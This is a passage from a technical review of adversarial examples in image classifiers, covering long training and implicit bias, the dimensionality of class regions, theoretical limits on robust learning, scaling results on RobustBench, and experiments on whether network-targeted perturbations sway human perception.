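More weight on the low-variance feature makes this classifier more robust but makes Tanay and Griffin's less robust. This is because the two classes here are far apart along the beak feature, although each varies little along it, while the classes in the tilting example do not differ along the second axis at all. Low variance within a class is therefore not enough to tell whether a weight is harmful.

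Gradient descent learns the beak feature slowly. The step size has to be small enough for the direction in which the loss curves most steeply, which makes it much too small for a low-variance direction like the beak feature. In the preprint, the number of steps needed in a low-variance direction grows with the square of the ratio between the larger and smaller standard deviations. If the standard deviation of wing length is 100 times that of the beak feature, learning the beak feature takes on the order of 10,000 times as many steps as learning wing length. The loss can look small long before then, because wing length alone classifies most examples.

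Adversarial training would speed this up by spreading out the training images in the low-variance directions. *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (2019) reaches the related conclusion that standard gradient methods may need exponentially many steps to move the boundary far from the data, but do so quickly when combined with adversarial training.

Haldar and colleagues tested their account by training small convolutional networks for much longer than usual, without adversarial examples. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the training loss was close to zero after about 10 passes through the data, but robust accuracy kept rising across 1,000 passes. It rose faster with an approximate second-order method, which adapts the step size to the curvature in each direction, and reached about 80% on MNIST and 40% on Fashion-MNIST at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. On CIFAR-10, 4,000 passes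 with an ordinary optimiser gave about 60% robust accuracy at 8/255. In their preprint, they compare this with 47.04% for a standard form of adversarial training and 0% for ordinary training.

Networks with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network during training, did not improve with longer training. Haldar and colleagues attribute this to a different implicit bias, in which training tends to give all examples similar margins instead of enlarging the smallest margin, as it does in ordinary ReLU networks. Many standard image networks, including ResNets, use batch normalisation, so longer training might not help them.

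These robust accuracies need stronger tests, because the preprint's main experiments used only projected gradient descent, the standard repeated gradient attack. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes models that kept about 80% to 90% accuracy under this attack but were completely broken by others.

Very long training could produce the same illusion. The scores grow with the weights, and the loss and its gradient become extremely small. Once the correct class's score leads by about 100, 32-bit arithmetic may round the gradient to zero, which leaves the attack with no direction to follow. Multiplying all the scores by a constant has this effect without moving the boundary. Batch normalisation could limit the growth of the scores, so the failure of networks that use it to improve also fits this explanation. Attacks that follow the difference between two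 scores instead of the loss, or that use no gradients, would help show whether the boundary had moved away from the images.

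## How much of the input space each class occupies

Theories about decision boundaries concern the neighbourhood of each image. Salvatore and colleagues instead consider every possible input that a network would confidently call a cat, whether or not it looks like one. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for "cat". For a class $c$ and a confidence threshold $\tau$, it is

$$P_c=\{x\in[0,1]^D : p_c(x)\ge\tau\},$$

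where $D$ is the number of input dimensions and $p_c(x)$ is the probability the network gives to the class. On ImageNet, they set $\tau$ to 0.8.

One proposal is that an ordinary network's perceptual manifolds, the sets of inputs it assigns to each class, have almost as many dimensions as the input space, while natural images of a class have about 20. A set with so many dimensions can pass close to every point, so every photograph would be close to every class. Adversarial examples would then lie off the data manifold, as in the off-manifold account, but they would arise because the wrong class occupies so much of the space there. The dimpled manifold model instead attributes them to the decision boundary staying close to the data.

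### Counting dimensions

Nobody can list all the images in a perceptual manifold, so Salvatore and colleagues sample them. They start with random pixels and repeatedly change them in the direction that most increases the log-probability of the class, keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. They stop when the probability reaches the threshold, then start again from new random pixels. They use two methods to estimate the manifold's number of dimensions from up to a million of these images.

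The participation ratio uses the variances $\lambda_i$ of the samples along their principal directions:

$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\big(\sum_i\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10. If one direction has 90% of the variance and a second has the rest, the ratio is about 1.2.

To estimate dimension, the two-nearest-neighbours method divides each sample's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to the nearest. In $d$ dimensions, this ratio exceeds $m$ with probability $m^{-d}$, so its median is 1.41 in two dimensions and 1.035 in 20. The number of samples needed to estimate $d$ reliably grows exponentially with $d$. Too few samples make the estimate too low, so all the method's figures for networks are lower bounds.

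Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) warn in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* that the participation ratio also depends on the number of samples. On CIFAR-10 it levels off as the number of samples approaches a million. For the ordinary ImageNet network and for CLIP, a network that matches images to captions, it is still rising, so the measured value is a lower bound.

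In an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the region assigned to each class has a participation ratio of about 3,060, out of 3,072 input dimensions. Natural images of a class have a ratio of about 10, or 24 by the other method. For an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the ratio is over 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for natural images. CLIP gives similarly high values for captions such as "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of random letters. All the sampled CLIP images look like noise.

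### The ellipsoid model

Salvatore and colleagues use a simple model to show why more dimensions should bring a class closer. They treat the class as a solid $d$-dimensional ellipsoid with its centre at a random point in the cube of possible images. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

$$\frac{D-d}{6}+\Big(\max\big\{0,\ \sqrt{d/6}-R\big\}\Big)^2,$$

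where $R$ is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's semi-axes. The first term covers the directions in which the ellipsoid has no width. The second measures how far the image lies beyond the ellipsoid's edge in the other directions.

The table gives the formula's results for CIFAR-10, with $D=3{,}072$ and several values of $R$ chosen for illustration. Each distance is the square root of the expected squared distance.

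| Dimensions $d$ | Radius $R$ | Squared distance | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Any | 509 to 512 | 22.6 |
| 3,060 | 1 | 468 | 21.6 |
| 3,060 | 16 | 45 | 6.7 |
| 3,060 | 22.6 or more | 2 | 1.4 |

A random image is about as far from a class with 20 dimensions as it is from another random image. It can be much closer to a class with 3,060 dimensions, but only if that class is also wide. For comparison, random images have a root-mean-square distance of 16 from the centre of the cube.

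The last row may also explain why random noise is harmless. A flat 3,060-dimensional sheet has no volume in a 3,072-dimensional space, so a random step has zero probability of landing exactly on it, even if it starts very close.

The number of dimensions alone is a poor guide to volume. Salvatore and colleagues describe the mismatch between classifiers and people as exponential because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. But volume also depends on width. A 3,072-dimensional cube with sides of 0.9 fills less than one part in $10^{140}$ of a cube with sides of 1. The ten CIFAR-10 classes also can't each fill most of the input space, since no image can belong to two classes with more than 50% confidence in each.

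### Eighteen networks

If high dimension makes networks vulnerable, more robust networks should have lower-dimensional perceptual manifolds. Salvatore and colleagues found this correlation across 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, and again on ImageNet. The average squared distance from a random starting image to the sampled image also grew as the dimension fell, from close to zero for the highest-dimensional manifolds to about 600 for the lowest.

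These distances are upper bounds, because the search doesn't look for the nearest member of the class. A squared distance of 600 is a length of about 24.5. Attacks no longer than 1.74 change the most robust networks' answers on more than a quarter of images, although an attack only has to change the answer, not make the network confident in a chosen class. For the class "truck", starting from photographs instead of noise gave slightly shorter distances that closely tracked those from noise.

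Even the most robust networks had an average participation ratio of about 250, roughly 25 times that of natural images. The directions in which their samples varied most were barely closer to those of natural images than expected by chance. Natural images have much more power in coarse patterns than in fine ones. Samples from ordinary networks have about equal power in both, and those from robust networks fall in between.

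Recognisable samples appeared only in the lowest-dimensional classes. In a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, the recognisable samples were deer, dogs and horses, whose classes had participation ratios of 80, 133 and 140. In a network with 43.21% robust accuracy, the classes had ratios between 1,397 and 3,016, and no samples were recognisable.

### What the search brings with it

The random starting images may account for much of the measured dimension. In its basic form, the search turns each starting image into exactly one final image, so the final images vary because the starting images do. If every search began with a plain colour, three numbers would determine the final image. Images of random pixels already vary in 3,072 dimensions before the network has any influence.

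For an ordinary network, the search barely moves, so the samples are still close to the noise they started from. Their variances cluster around 0.1 in every direction, and a random colour value has a variance of 1/12, or about 0.083. Noise with equal variance in $D$ directions has an estimated participation ratio of about

$$\frac{D}{1+D/N}$$

when there are $N$ samples. With a million samples, this is 3,063 for the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10 and about 131,000 for 150,528 dimensions. Noise that no network had altered would therefore give nearly the same results as the ordinary networks. The random-letter caption's high score is then no surprise.

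The remaining finding is that almost any random image is a tiny change away from one the classifier labels "cat" with high confidence. This is a striking failure, but a participation ratio of 3,060 adds little to it.

The starting noise could also produce part of the correlation with robustness. A more robust network needs larger input changes to reach high confidence, so the search travels further. If these larger changes add a variance of 10 along each of ten directions shared by all the samples, the participation ratio falls from 3,072 to about 122, although the noise varies as much as before in every other direction. Robustness would then lower the measured dimension, rather than a lower dimension making the network more robust. The two-nearest-neighbours estimate also falls as robustness rises, but it uses the same samples.

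Salvatore and colleagues argue that reliance on non-robust features would not explain why a class's whole perceptual manifold shrinks. But a network that doesn't respond to faint cues would also require larger input changes, so its samples would end up further from the noise. None of the 18 networks was trained to have lower-dimensional perceptual manifolds, so a better test would be to train some that way and check whether they become robust.

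### Robust classifiers with large classes

In the usual mathematical sense, nearly every perceptual manifold has the full 3,072 dimensions, because a network's scores are continuous. This is also true for robust networks and for people, who still see a cat after a slight change to any pixel. On a limited sample, the participation ratio and the two-nearest-neighbours method instead measure how the samples spread out.

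The figures of 10 and 24 describe natural images, which are only some of the images people can recognise. Suppose someone can still recognise a cat when it occupies a quarter of a CIFAR-10 image and random pixels fill the rest. If the small cat pictures vary equally in ten directions, with a standard deviation of 0.25 per colour value, such images have a participation ratio of about 234, close to the average for the most robust networks.

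A classifier can also be robust when its classes have far more dimensions than the natural images do. Suppose every natural image is a single shade of grey, between 0 and 0.2 for "dark" and between 0.8 and 1 for "light". A classifier averages the colour values and labels an image "light" with high confidence if the average is above 0.55. Random pixels average about 0.5, so a change of length 2.8 is enough to get a random image confidently labelled "light". The resulting samples are still mostly noise, with a participation ratio close to 3,072, while the natural images in each class vary in only one dimension. Yet even the lightest "dark" image needs a change of length 19 before the classifier confidently labels it "light", and that change would be obvious.

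This contradicts the general claim by Salvatore and colleagues that robustness requires machine and human perceptual manifolds to have similar dimensions. It leaves open whether high dimension contributes to the failures of trained image networks. For those networks, the "truck" experiment found that distances from noise and distances from photographs are correlated.

### Starting from photographs

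An earlier study of the same sets shows that high estimates don't depend on starting from noise. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (2022), which shares two authors with the 2026 paper, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues started from a training image of another class and searched for an image of the target class by moving only along $d$ random directions. A flat slice with $d$ dimensions generally meets a flat set with $e$ dimensions once $d+e$ reaches $D$. If slices with $d^*$ dimensions are just large enough to reach the class, its estimated dimension is therefore $D-d^*$.

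For a ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, the estimate exceeded 3,000 for every class, so fewer than 72 random directions were typically enough to reach any of them. The researchers saw no effect from changing how they chose the starting images. But the method doesn't limit how far the search can go, so it doesn't show that the required changes were small.

For a curved or bounded set, this estimate also depends on how wide an angle the set spans when seen from the starting image, not only on its dimension. For example, the estimate for a solid 3,072-dimensional ball would be only about 768 if the ball's radius were half the distance from the starting image to its centre.

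Fort and colleagues compared many networks and found that those with higher-dimensional class regions were more robust to random noise and to a standard set of 15 image corruptions. They did not measure robust accuracy, so this result doesn't contradict the later correlation. But it shows that a large class region can be an advantage, since the region for "cat" includes slightly altered cats as well as meaningless noise.

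Fort and colleagues also found that networks trained on small subsets of CIFAR-10 had much lower-dimensional classes than networks trained on the full set. If low dimension protects against attacks, the networks trained on less data should be harder to fool. Fort and colleagues did not test this, but Stutz and colleagues found on letters and other simple images that the amount of training data hardly changed the success of ordinary attacks. Training on shuffled labels also lowered the dimension, but Nakkiran's experiment with black and white images suggests that memorising wrong labels makes a network easier to fool.

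### Whether every class is close

If every photograph is close to every class, an attacker should be able to choose which wrong class the classifier outputs without changing the image much more. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) found in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* that attacks aimed at a chosen class needed only modestly larger changes than attacks that accepted any wrong class, and that the difference shrank as image resolution increased. This fits the proposal, but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues derive the same prediction from concentration of measure, without using the dimension of perceptual manifolds.

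The size of the change needed to reach a class can still vary greatly between classes. For Ford and colleagues' panda photograph, the nearest "miniature poodle" input that an attack found was about eight times as far away as the nearest "indri" input.

Measurements also show that the regions a network assigns to wrong classes come close to a photograph in many directions, but not in all. Paiton and colleagues found the decision boundary nearby in 50 directions. When they mixed these directions at random in an ordinary network, up to 60% of the mixtures did not reach the boundary within the range of valid pixel values.

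The number of dimensions also doesn't determine which directions lead to a wrong class. Two networks could each have a 3,060-dimensional region for "cat" and still have completely different shortest routes to it from the same dog photograph. High dimension alone therefore doesn't explain why attacks transfer between networks, or why networks trained on relabelled adversarial examples can recognise real cats.

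## Whether more data or larger models remove the failure, and what human vision shows

Training sets and networks have grown enormously since researchers first described adversarial examples, and people seem far more robust than any network. Scale and human vision therefore offer two ways to test the accounts against each other. None of the accounts makes exact predictions, but they suggest roughly the following:

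| Account | More data or larger networks | People shown a network's perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Non-robust features | Ordinary training keeps using fragile cues, however much data it has | No effect if people ignore the cues; a slight pull towards the target class if the cues are faint parts of visible patterns |
| Overfitting and adversarial bugs | More data helps | No effect |
| Superposition | Wider networks help, if the number of features stays the same | No effect, unless brains and networks overlap the same features |
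| Concentration of measure | Robustness rises slowly as errors become rarer | People also have errors nearby, but not necessarily the same ones |
| Leaving the data manifold | More natural images do not help, because they also lie on the manifold | No effect |

### How many examples robustness needs

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, argue that a training set can be large enough for standard accuracy but too small for robust accuracy. In their main model, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the input has $d$ dimensions:

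$$x\sim\mathcal{N}(y\,\theta,\ \sigma^2 I),\qquad \|\theta\|_2\approx\sqrt d.$$

The learner does not know the mean $\theta$ and has to estimate it from $n$ examples. Schmidt and colleagues prove three results, in which $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants that may differ from one result to the next:

- If $\sigma\le c_1 d^{1/4}$, one example is enough for standard accuracy. A linear classifier with weights $yx$ has an error of at most 1%, with high probability.
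- Under the same condition, averaging $yx$ over $n\ge c_2\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ examples gives a robust error of at most 1%, with high probability. This holds for ℓ∞ budgets between $\tfrac14 d^{-1/4}$ and $\tfrac14$.
- If $\sigma=c_1 d^{1/4}$ and $\theta$ is itself drawn from a standard normal distribution, every learning algorithm with $n\le c_2\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples has an expected robust error of at least $\tfrac12(1-1/d)$. Always giving the same answer would do about as well.

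Suppose each input has 10,000 coordinates, each with a mean of $+1$ or $-1$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 5. A classifier learned from one example gets about one new input in 20,000 wrong. An attacker who can change each coordinate by 0.25, a twentieth of $\sigma$, makes it fail about half the time. Averaging four examples cuts the error rate under this attack to about one in 3,000. In a million dimensions, with $\sigma$ growing as the theorem requires, 40 examples are needed to limit the attack's effect to the same share of the score as four did in 10,000 dimensions.

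The lower bound holds for every algorithm because a small sample gives little information about each coordinate of $\theta$. The learner's best estimate of a coordinate typically has size $\sqrt n/\sigma$. If every estimate is smaller than ε, the attacker can subtract all of them, and each coordinate of the remaining mean is equally likely to be positive or negative. A single perturbation per class works against every classifier learned from those examples.

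Unlike in the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, a classifier can be both accurate and robust in this model. In the example with 10,000 inputs, anyone who knew $\theta$ would almost never make a mistake, even under attack.

Schmidt and colleagues found that a network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 fitted the training images completely, even under attack, but had only 47% robust accuracy on test images, compared with about 87% standard accuracy. On MNIST, robust test accuracy was around 90%, close to robust accuracy on the training images. They suggest that MNIST is easier because its pixels are nearly all black or white, so rounding them removes small changes. In a second model, where inputs are $+1$ or $-1$, linear classifiers still need extra data, but rounding the inputs first removes that need.

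In the Gaussian model, plain averaging becomes robust once it has enough examples, even without attacks during training. In experiments by Stutz and colleagues, however, extra data made ordinarily trained image networks more accurate but hardly more robust. A shortage of data may therefore limit adversarial training, but it does not explain why ordinary training fails.

### Robust classifiers that are hard to learn

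*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) lists four possible reasons why known learning algorithms produce vulnerable classifiers. There may be no robust classifier, finding one may take too much data, finding one may take too much computation, or researchers may not have found the right algorithm yet.

One argument against blaming a shortage of data considers a learner with a finite list of candidate classifiers, one of which is robust. The probability that a bad candidate looks good on a sample falls exponentially with the sample's size, so the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. With $2^d$ candidates, the learner needs a number of examples proportional to $d$, but checking all the candidates would take time exponential in $d$.

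Their main theorem shows that computation can be the obstacle. They construct a classification task with these properties:

- A simple linear classifier can learn it quickly, though not robustly.
- A modest number of examples contains enough information to learn a classifier that withstands large changes.
- No efficient statistical-query algorithm can learn a classifier that withstands even small ones.

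A statistical-query algorithm learns only from approximate averages over the data, such as the average gradient of a loss. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train networks, fits this description. In the task, both classes look like ordinary Gaussian noise except in a few hidden directions, where they are well separated. Even in those directions, many of their averages match those of the noise, so finding the directions takes exponentially many queries.

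The proof does not cover methods that compare individual examples, such as labelling an input by its nearest neighbour, although Bubeck and colleagues believe the task is hard for these methods too. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) removes the restriction to statistical queries by relying on a standard cryptographic assumption. The robust classifier in this paper's task can withstand changes comparable in size to the inputs themselves.

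These theorems show that such hardness is possible, but not that photographs are hard in this way. Human vision is only weak evidence that they are not. If people recognise photographs robustly, computing a robust answer is feasible, but gradient descent may still be unable to learn to do it from labelled images.

### Parameters needed for a smooth fit

The size of the network could be another limit. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant $\mathrm{Lip}(f)$, the most a model's output can change per unit of distance in the input. They consider models with $p$ parameters that fit $n$ training examples in $d$ dimensions, and assume that:

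- The output depends smoothly on the parameters, whose size is at most polynomial in $n$ and $d$.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, a form of concentration of measure in which any smooth function is close to its average on nearly all inputs. A mixture of such distributions also qualifies.
- The labels contain some noise, with variance $\sigma^2>0$ that no function of the input can predict.

With high probability, every model whose mean squared training error is at least $\epsilon$ below the noise level then satisfies, up to logarithmic factors,

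$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ \gtrsim\ \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a margin of training error, not a perturbation budget. Fitting $n$ labels generally takes about $n$ parameters, but fitting them smoothly takes about $nd$.

The proof is a counting argument. Under isoperimetry, a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ cannot take two clearly different values, each on a large share of the inputs, so the chance that it fits $n$ random labels is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ distinguishable functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$.

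The bound quantifies Nakkiran's observation that memorising wrong labels makes a network's output change steeply. It applies only to a model that has fitted some of the noise, and Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training earlier could avoid this. The bound also concerns the Lipschitz constant, which is the steepest slope anywhere in input space. They point out that a model can fit noisy data and still be almost flat on average, so a large Lipschitz constant does not imply errors near most images.

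Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with earlier experiments on MNIST, in which robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. If the digits have an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law predicts that 1 to 10 million parameters are needed. For ImageNet, they estimate that robust networks need 10 to 100 billion parameters, compared with 0.1 to 1 billion in robustly trained networks at the time. They call these comparisons highly speculative. The ImageNet figure assumes an effective dimension in the thousands. They also cite an estimate of about 40, which would lower the figure to about 560 million under the same formula.

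*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proves a weaker bound, of order $\sqrt{n/p}$, for any distribution of inputs. Under this bound, a number of parameters proportional to $n$ might be enough. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), later work has extended laws of this kind from squared error to common classification losses.

Having enough parameters does not make a network robust. The ordinary WideResNet-28-10 on RobustBench has 0% robust accuracy, even though it has about 36 million parameters and $nd$ for CIFAR-10 is only about 1.5 million if the images have 30 effective dimensions.

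### What scaling has achieved

Adversarial training has improved steadily. The table gives selected CIFAR-10 results from RobustBench for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255:

| Year published | Additional training images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | Unlabelled real images | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2021 | 100 million generated images | 88.74% | 66.10% |
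| 2023 | 50 million generated images | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million generated images | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The 2024 result was still the highest in April 2026. RobustBench's top entry for CIFAR-100 at that time had 42.66% robust accuracy and 75.22% standard accuracy.

Extra images account for only part of the improvement. Better training methods raised a WideResNet-34-10 trained without them from 44.04% in 2018 to 58.04% in 2022. The quality of generated images also seems to matter. A WideResNet-28-10 reached 63.38% in 2021 with 100 million generated images, and 67.31% in 2023 with 20 million images from a better generator.

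RobustBench does not count generated images as extra data, because the generators are trained on the CIFAR-10 training images. Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound concerns the information in a sample, and a generator cannot add information about photographs outside its training set. So if generated images raise robust accuracy, earlier networks had not used all the information in the original 50,000 photographs.

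The 2024 network comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They adversarially trained WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images of varying quality. With perfectly realistic images, their fitted formula for the test loss is

$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E,$$

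where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images and $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. With high-quality images, the best use of extra computation is to increase $N$ and $D$ at about the same rate.

By this measure, earlier networks were too large for their training sets. A network with 79 million parameters reached 71.59% with the same amount of computation as the 2023 record holder, which had 267 million. A shortage of parameters was evidently not the main problem at this scale.

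The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time. Their best network used a little over $10^{21}$, so the prediction extrapolates by a factor of nearly a billion. It also assumes that the kind of network and the training method stay the same, although new methods produced much of the past improvement.

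### People on the same attacked images

To find out why the curve levels off below 100%, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that fooled their best network. Three members of the team classified these images without a time limit. Their average accuracy was about 64%, 25% lower than on the unmodified versions. If people classified the other 7,371 correctly, their accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%.

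The researchers judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. For example, one attacked picture of a horse no longer looked like a horse to people. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

Part of the remaining gap on CIFAR-10 therefore exists because the perturbation budget is large enough to alter the content of some of the small images. But people still correctly classified most of the images that fooled the network, so the budget does not explain all of the network's failures.

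The match between the two figures of about 90% is weaker evidence than it looks. The attacks targeted one network, and a more robust network might force an attacker to make more meaningful changes, which would fool people more often. The human figure also doesn't measure robust accuracy, because nobody optimised the attacks against people, and it comes from a very small sample of three researchers on the same team.

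### Perturbations that shift people's choices

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether perturbations made to fool ordinary networks also affect people, in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They attacked ten ImageNet networks at once, after adding a layer that blurs images as the eye does. The 38 participants saw each image for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a series of random patterns, and chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The perturbations changed colour values by up to 32 levels out of 255. They were visible, but people with unlimited time still generally recognised the original object.

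As a control, the researchers flipped each perturbation upside down before adding it. This keeps its size and texture but separates it from the parts of the image it was designed for. The original perturbations succeeded against networks outside the attacked group 57% to 89% of the time, while the flipped ones changed those networks' answers on fewer than 1.5% of images.

People made more mistakes with the original perturbations than with the flipped ones. This was true of 22 of the 35 participants who classified cats and dogs, 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 for broccoli and cabbage. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report that the error rate rose by 4 to 9 percentage points in an experiment with the same design and participant numbers. The data are probably the same.

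To address the possibility that the perturbations had only covered important parts of the object, Elsayed and colleagues used images that belonged to neither class on offer, such as an aeroplane altered so that the networks would classify it as a dog. Participants who had to choose between "cat" and "dog" picked the perturbation's target class more often than chance.

Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit and used much smaller changes, of 2 to 16 levels. In their most informative experiment, 389 people saw two versions of the same picture side by side, each altered towards a different class. For example, if one version of an omelette picture was altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", people might be asked which looked more like a cat or which looked more like a truck. The correct choice depends on the question, so a general preference for the sharper or less distorted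 image cannot explain the result.

Across all sizes of change, people agreed with the networks on about 55% to 57% of trials, where guessing gives 50%. With changes of only 2 levels, the figure was 52%, compared with 85.3% for a network not used to make the perturbations. If people guessed whenever the perturbation did not influence them, it influenced about 4% of their choices, compared with 71% of the network's. The effect in people is reliable but tiny, with a Cohen's $d$ (the average effect divided by the variation between participants) of 0.18.

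The type of network also mattered. On about 60% to 63% of trials, people judged perturbations from a self-attention network, a design similar to a vision transformer, to be more like the target class than those from a convolutional network. The self-attention network's perturbations followed edges more closely, and the network itself relied slightly more on shape when classifying images.

Other studies tested whether people agree with networks on a wider range of images designed to fool networks, including patterns that look like television static. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, people could often anticipate the network's label. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that agreement was weak and fell almost to chance after controlling for the choice of images and answers. People could sometimes guess from superficial features such as colour. Veerabadran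 and colleagues' reversed question guards against much of this problem because it uses the same two images for both answers.

### Shared cues and human errors

People's small bias towards the target class suggests that adversarial perturbations do not consist only of flaws peculiar to networks. It fits Springer and colleagues' proposal that non-robust features are often faint parts of patterns people can see, such as texture or edges. It also somewhat supports the claim that these features belong to the data, because people do not share a network's architecture, starting weights or training method.

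The experiments favour this result, however, because the researchers attacked several networks at once, which selects patterns that many networks share rather than the quirks of any one network. Nobody has shown that people respond to perturbations that don't transfer between networks, like Nakkiran's. The experiments also cannot show how much of each perturbation people respond to. A visible trace of "cat" could explain the human bias, while a different, invisible pattern causes most of the network's error.

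If the inevitability theorems based on concentration of measure applied to photographs, people would also misclassify inputs close to most images, but these errors would not necessarily lie in the same directions as a network's. The shared bias therefore does not support the theorems, and its absence would not have refuted them.

A direct test of human robustness would require an attack optimised against human vision. Elsayed and colleagues note that people with unlimited time may be genuinely more robust, perhaps because the brain's feedback connections let them re-examine an image. Or people may have adversarial examples that attacks on networks do not find. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest other differences between people and networks, including people's richer visual experience and knowledge of three-dimensional structure.

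Researchers have tested people mainly with attacks made for networks, which weakens the argument that robust classifiers must exist because people are robust. It is fairer to compare people with a network that the attacker could not access, and people are still far less affected than such a network.
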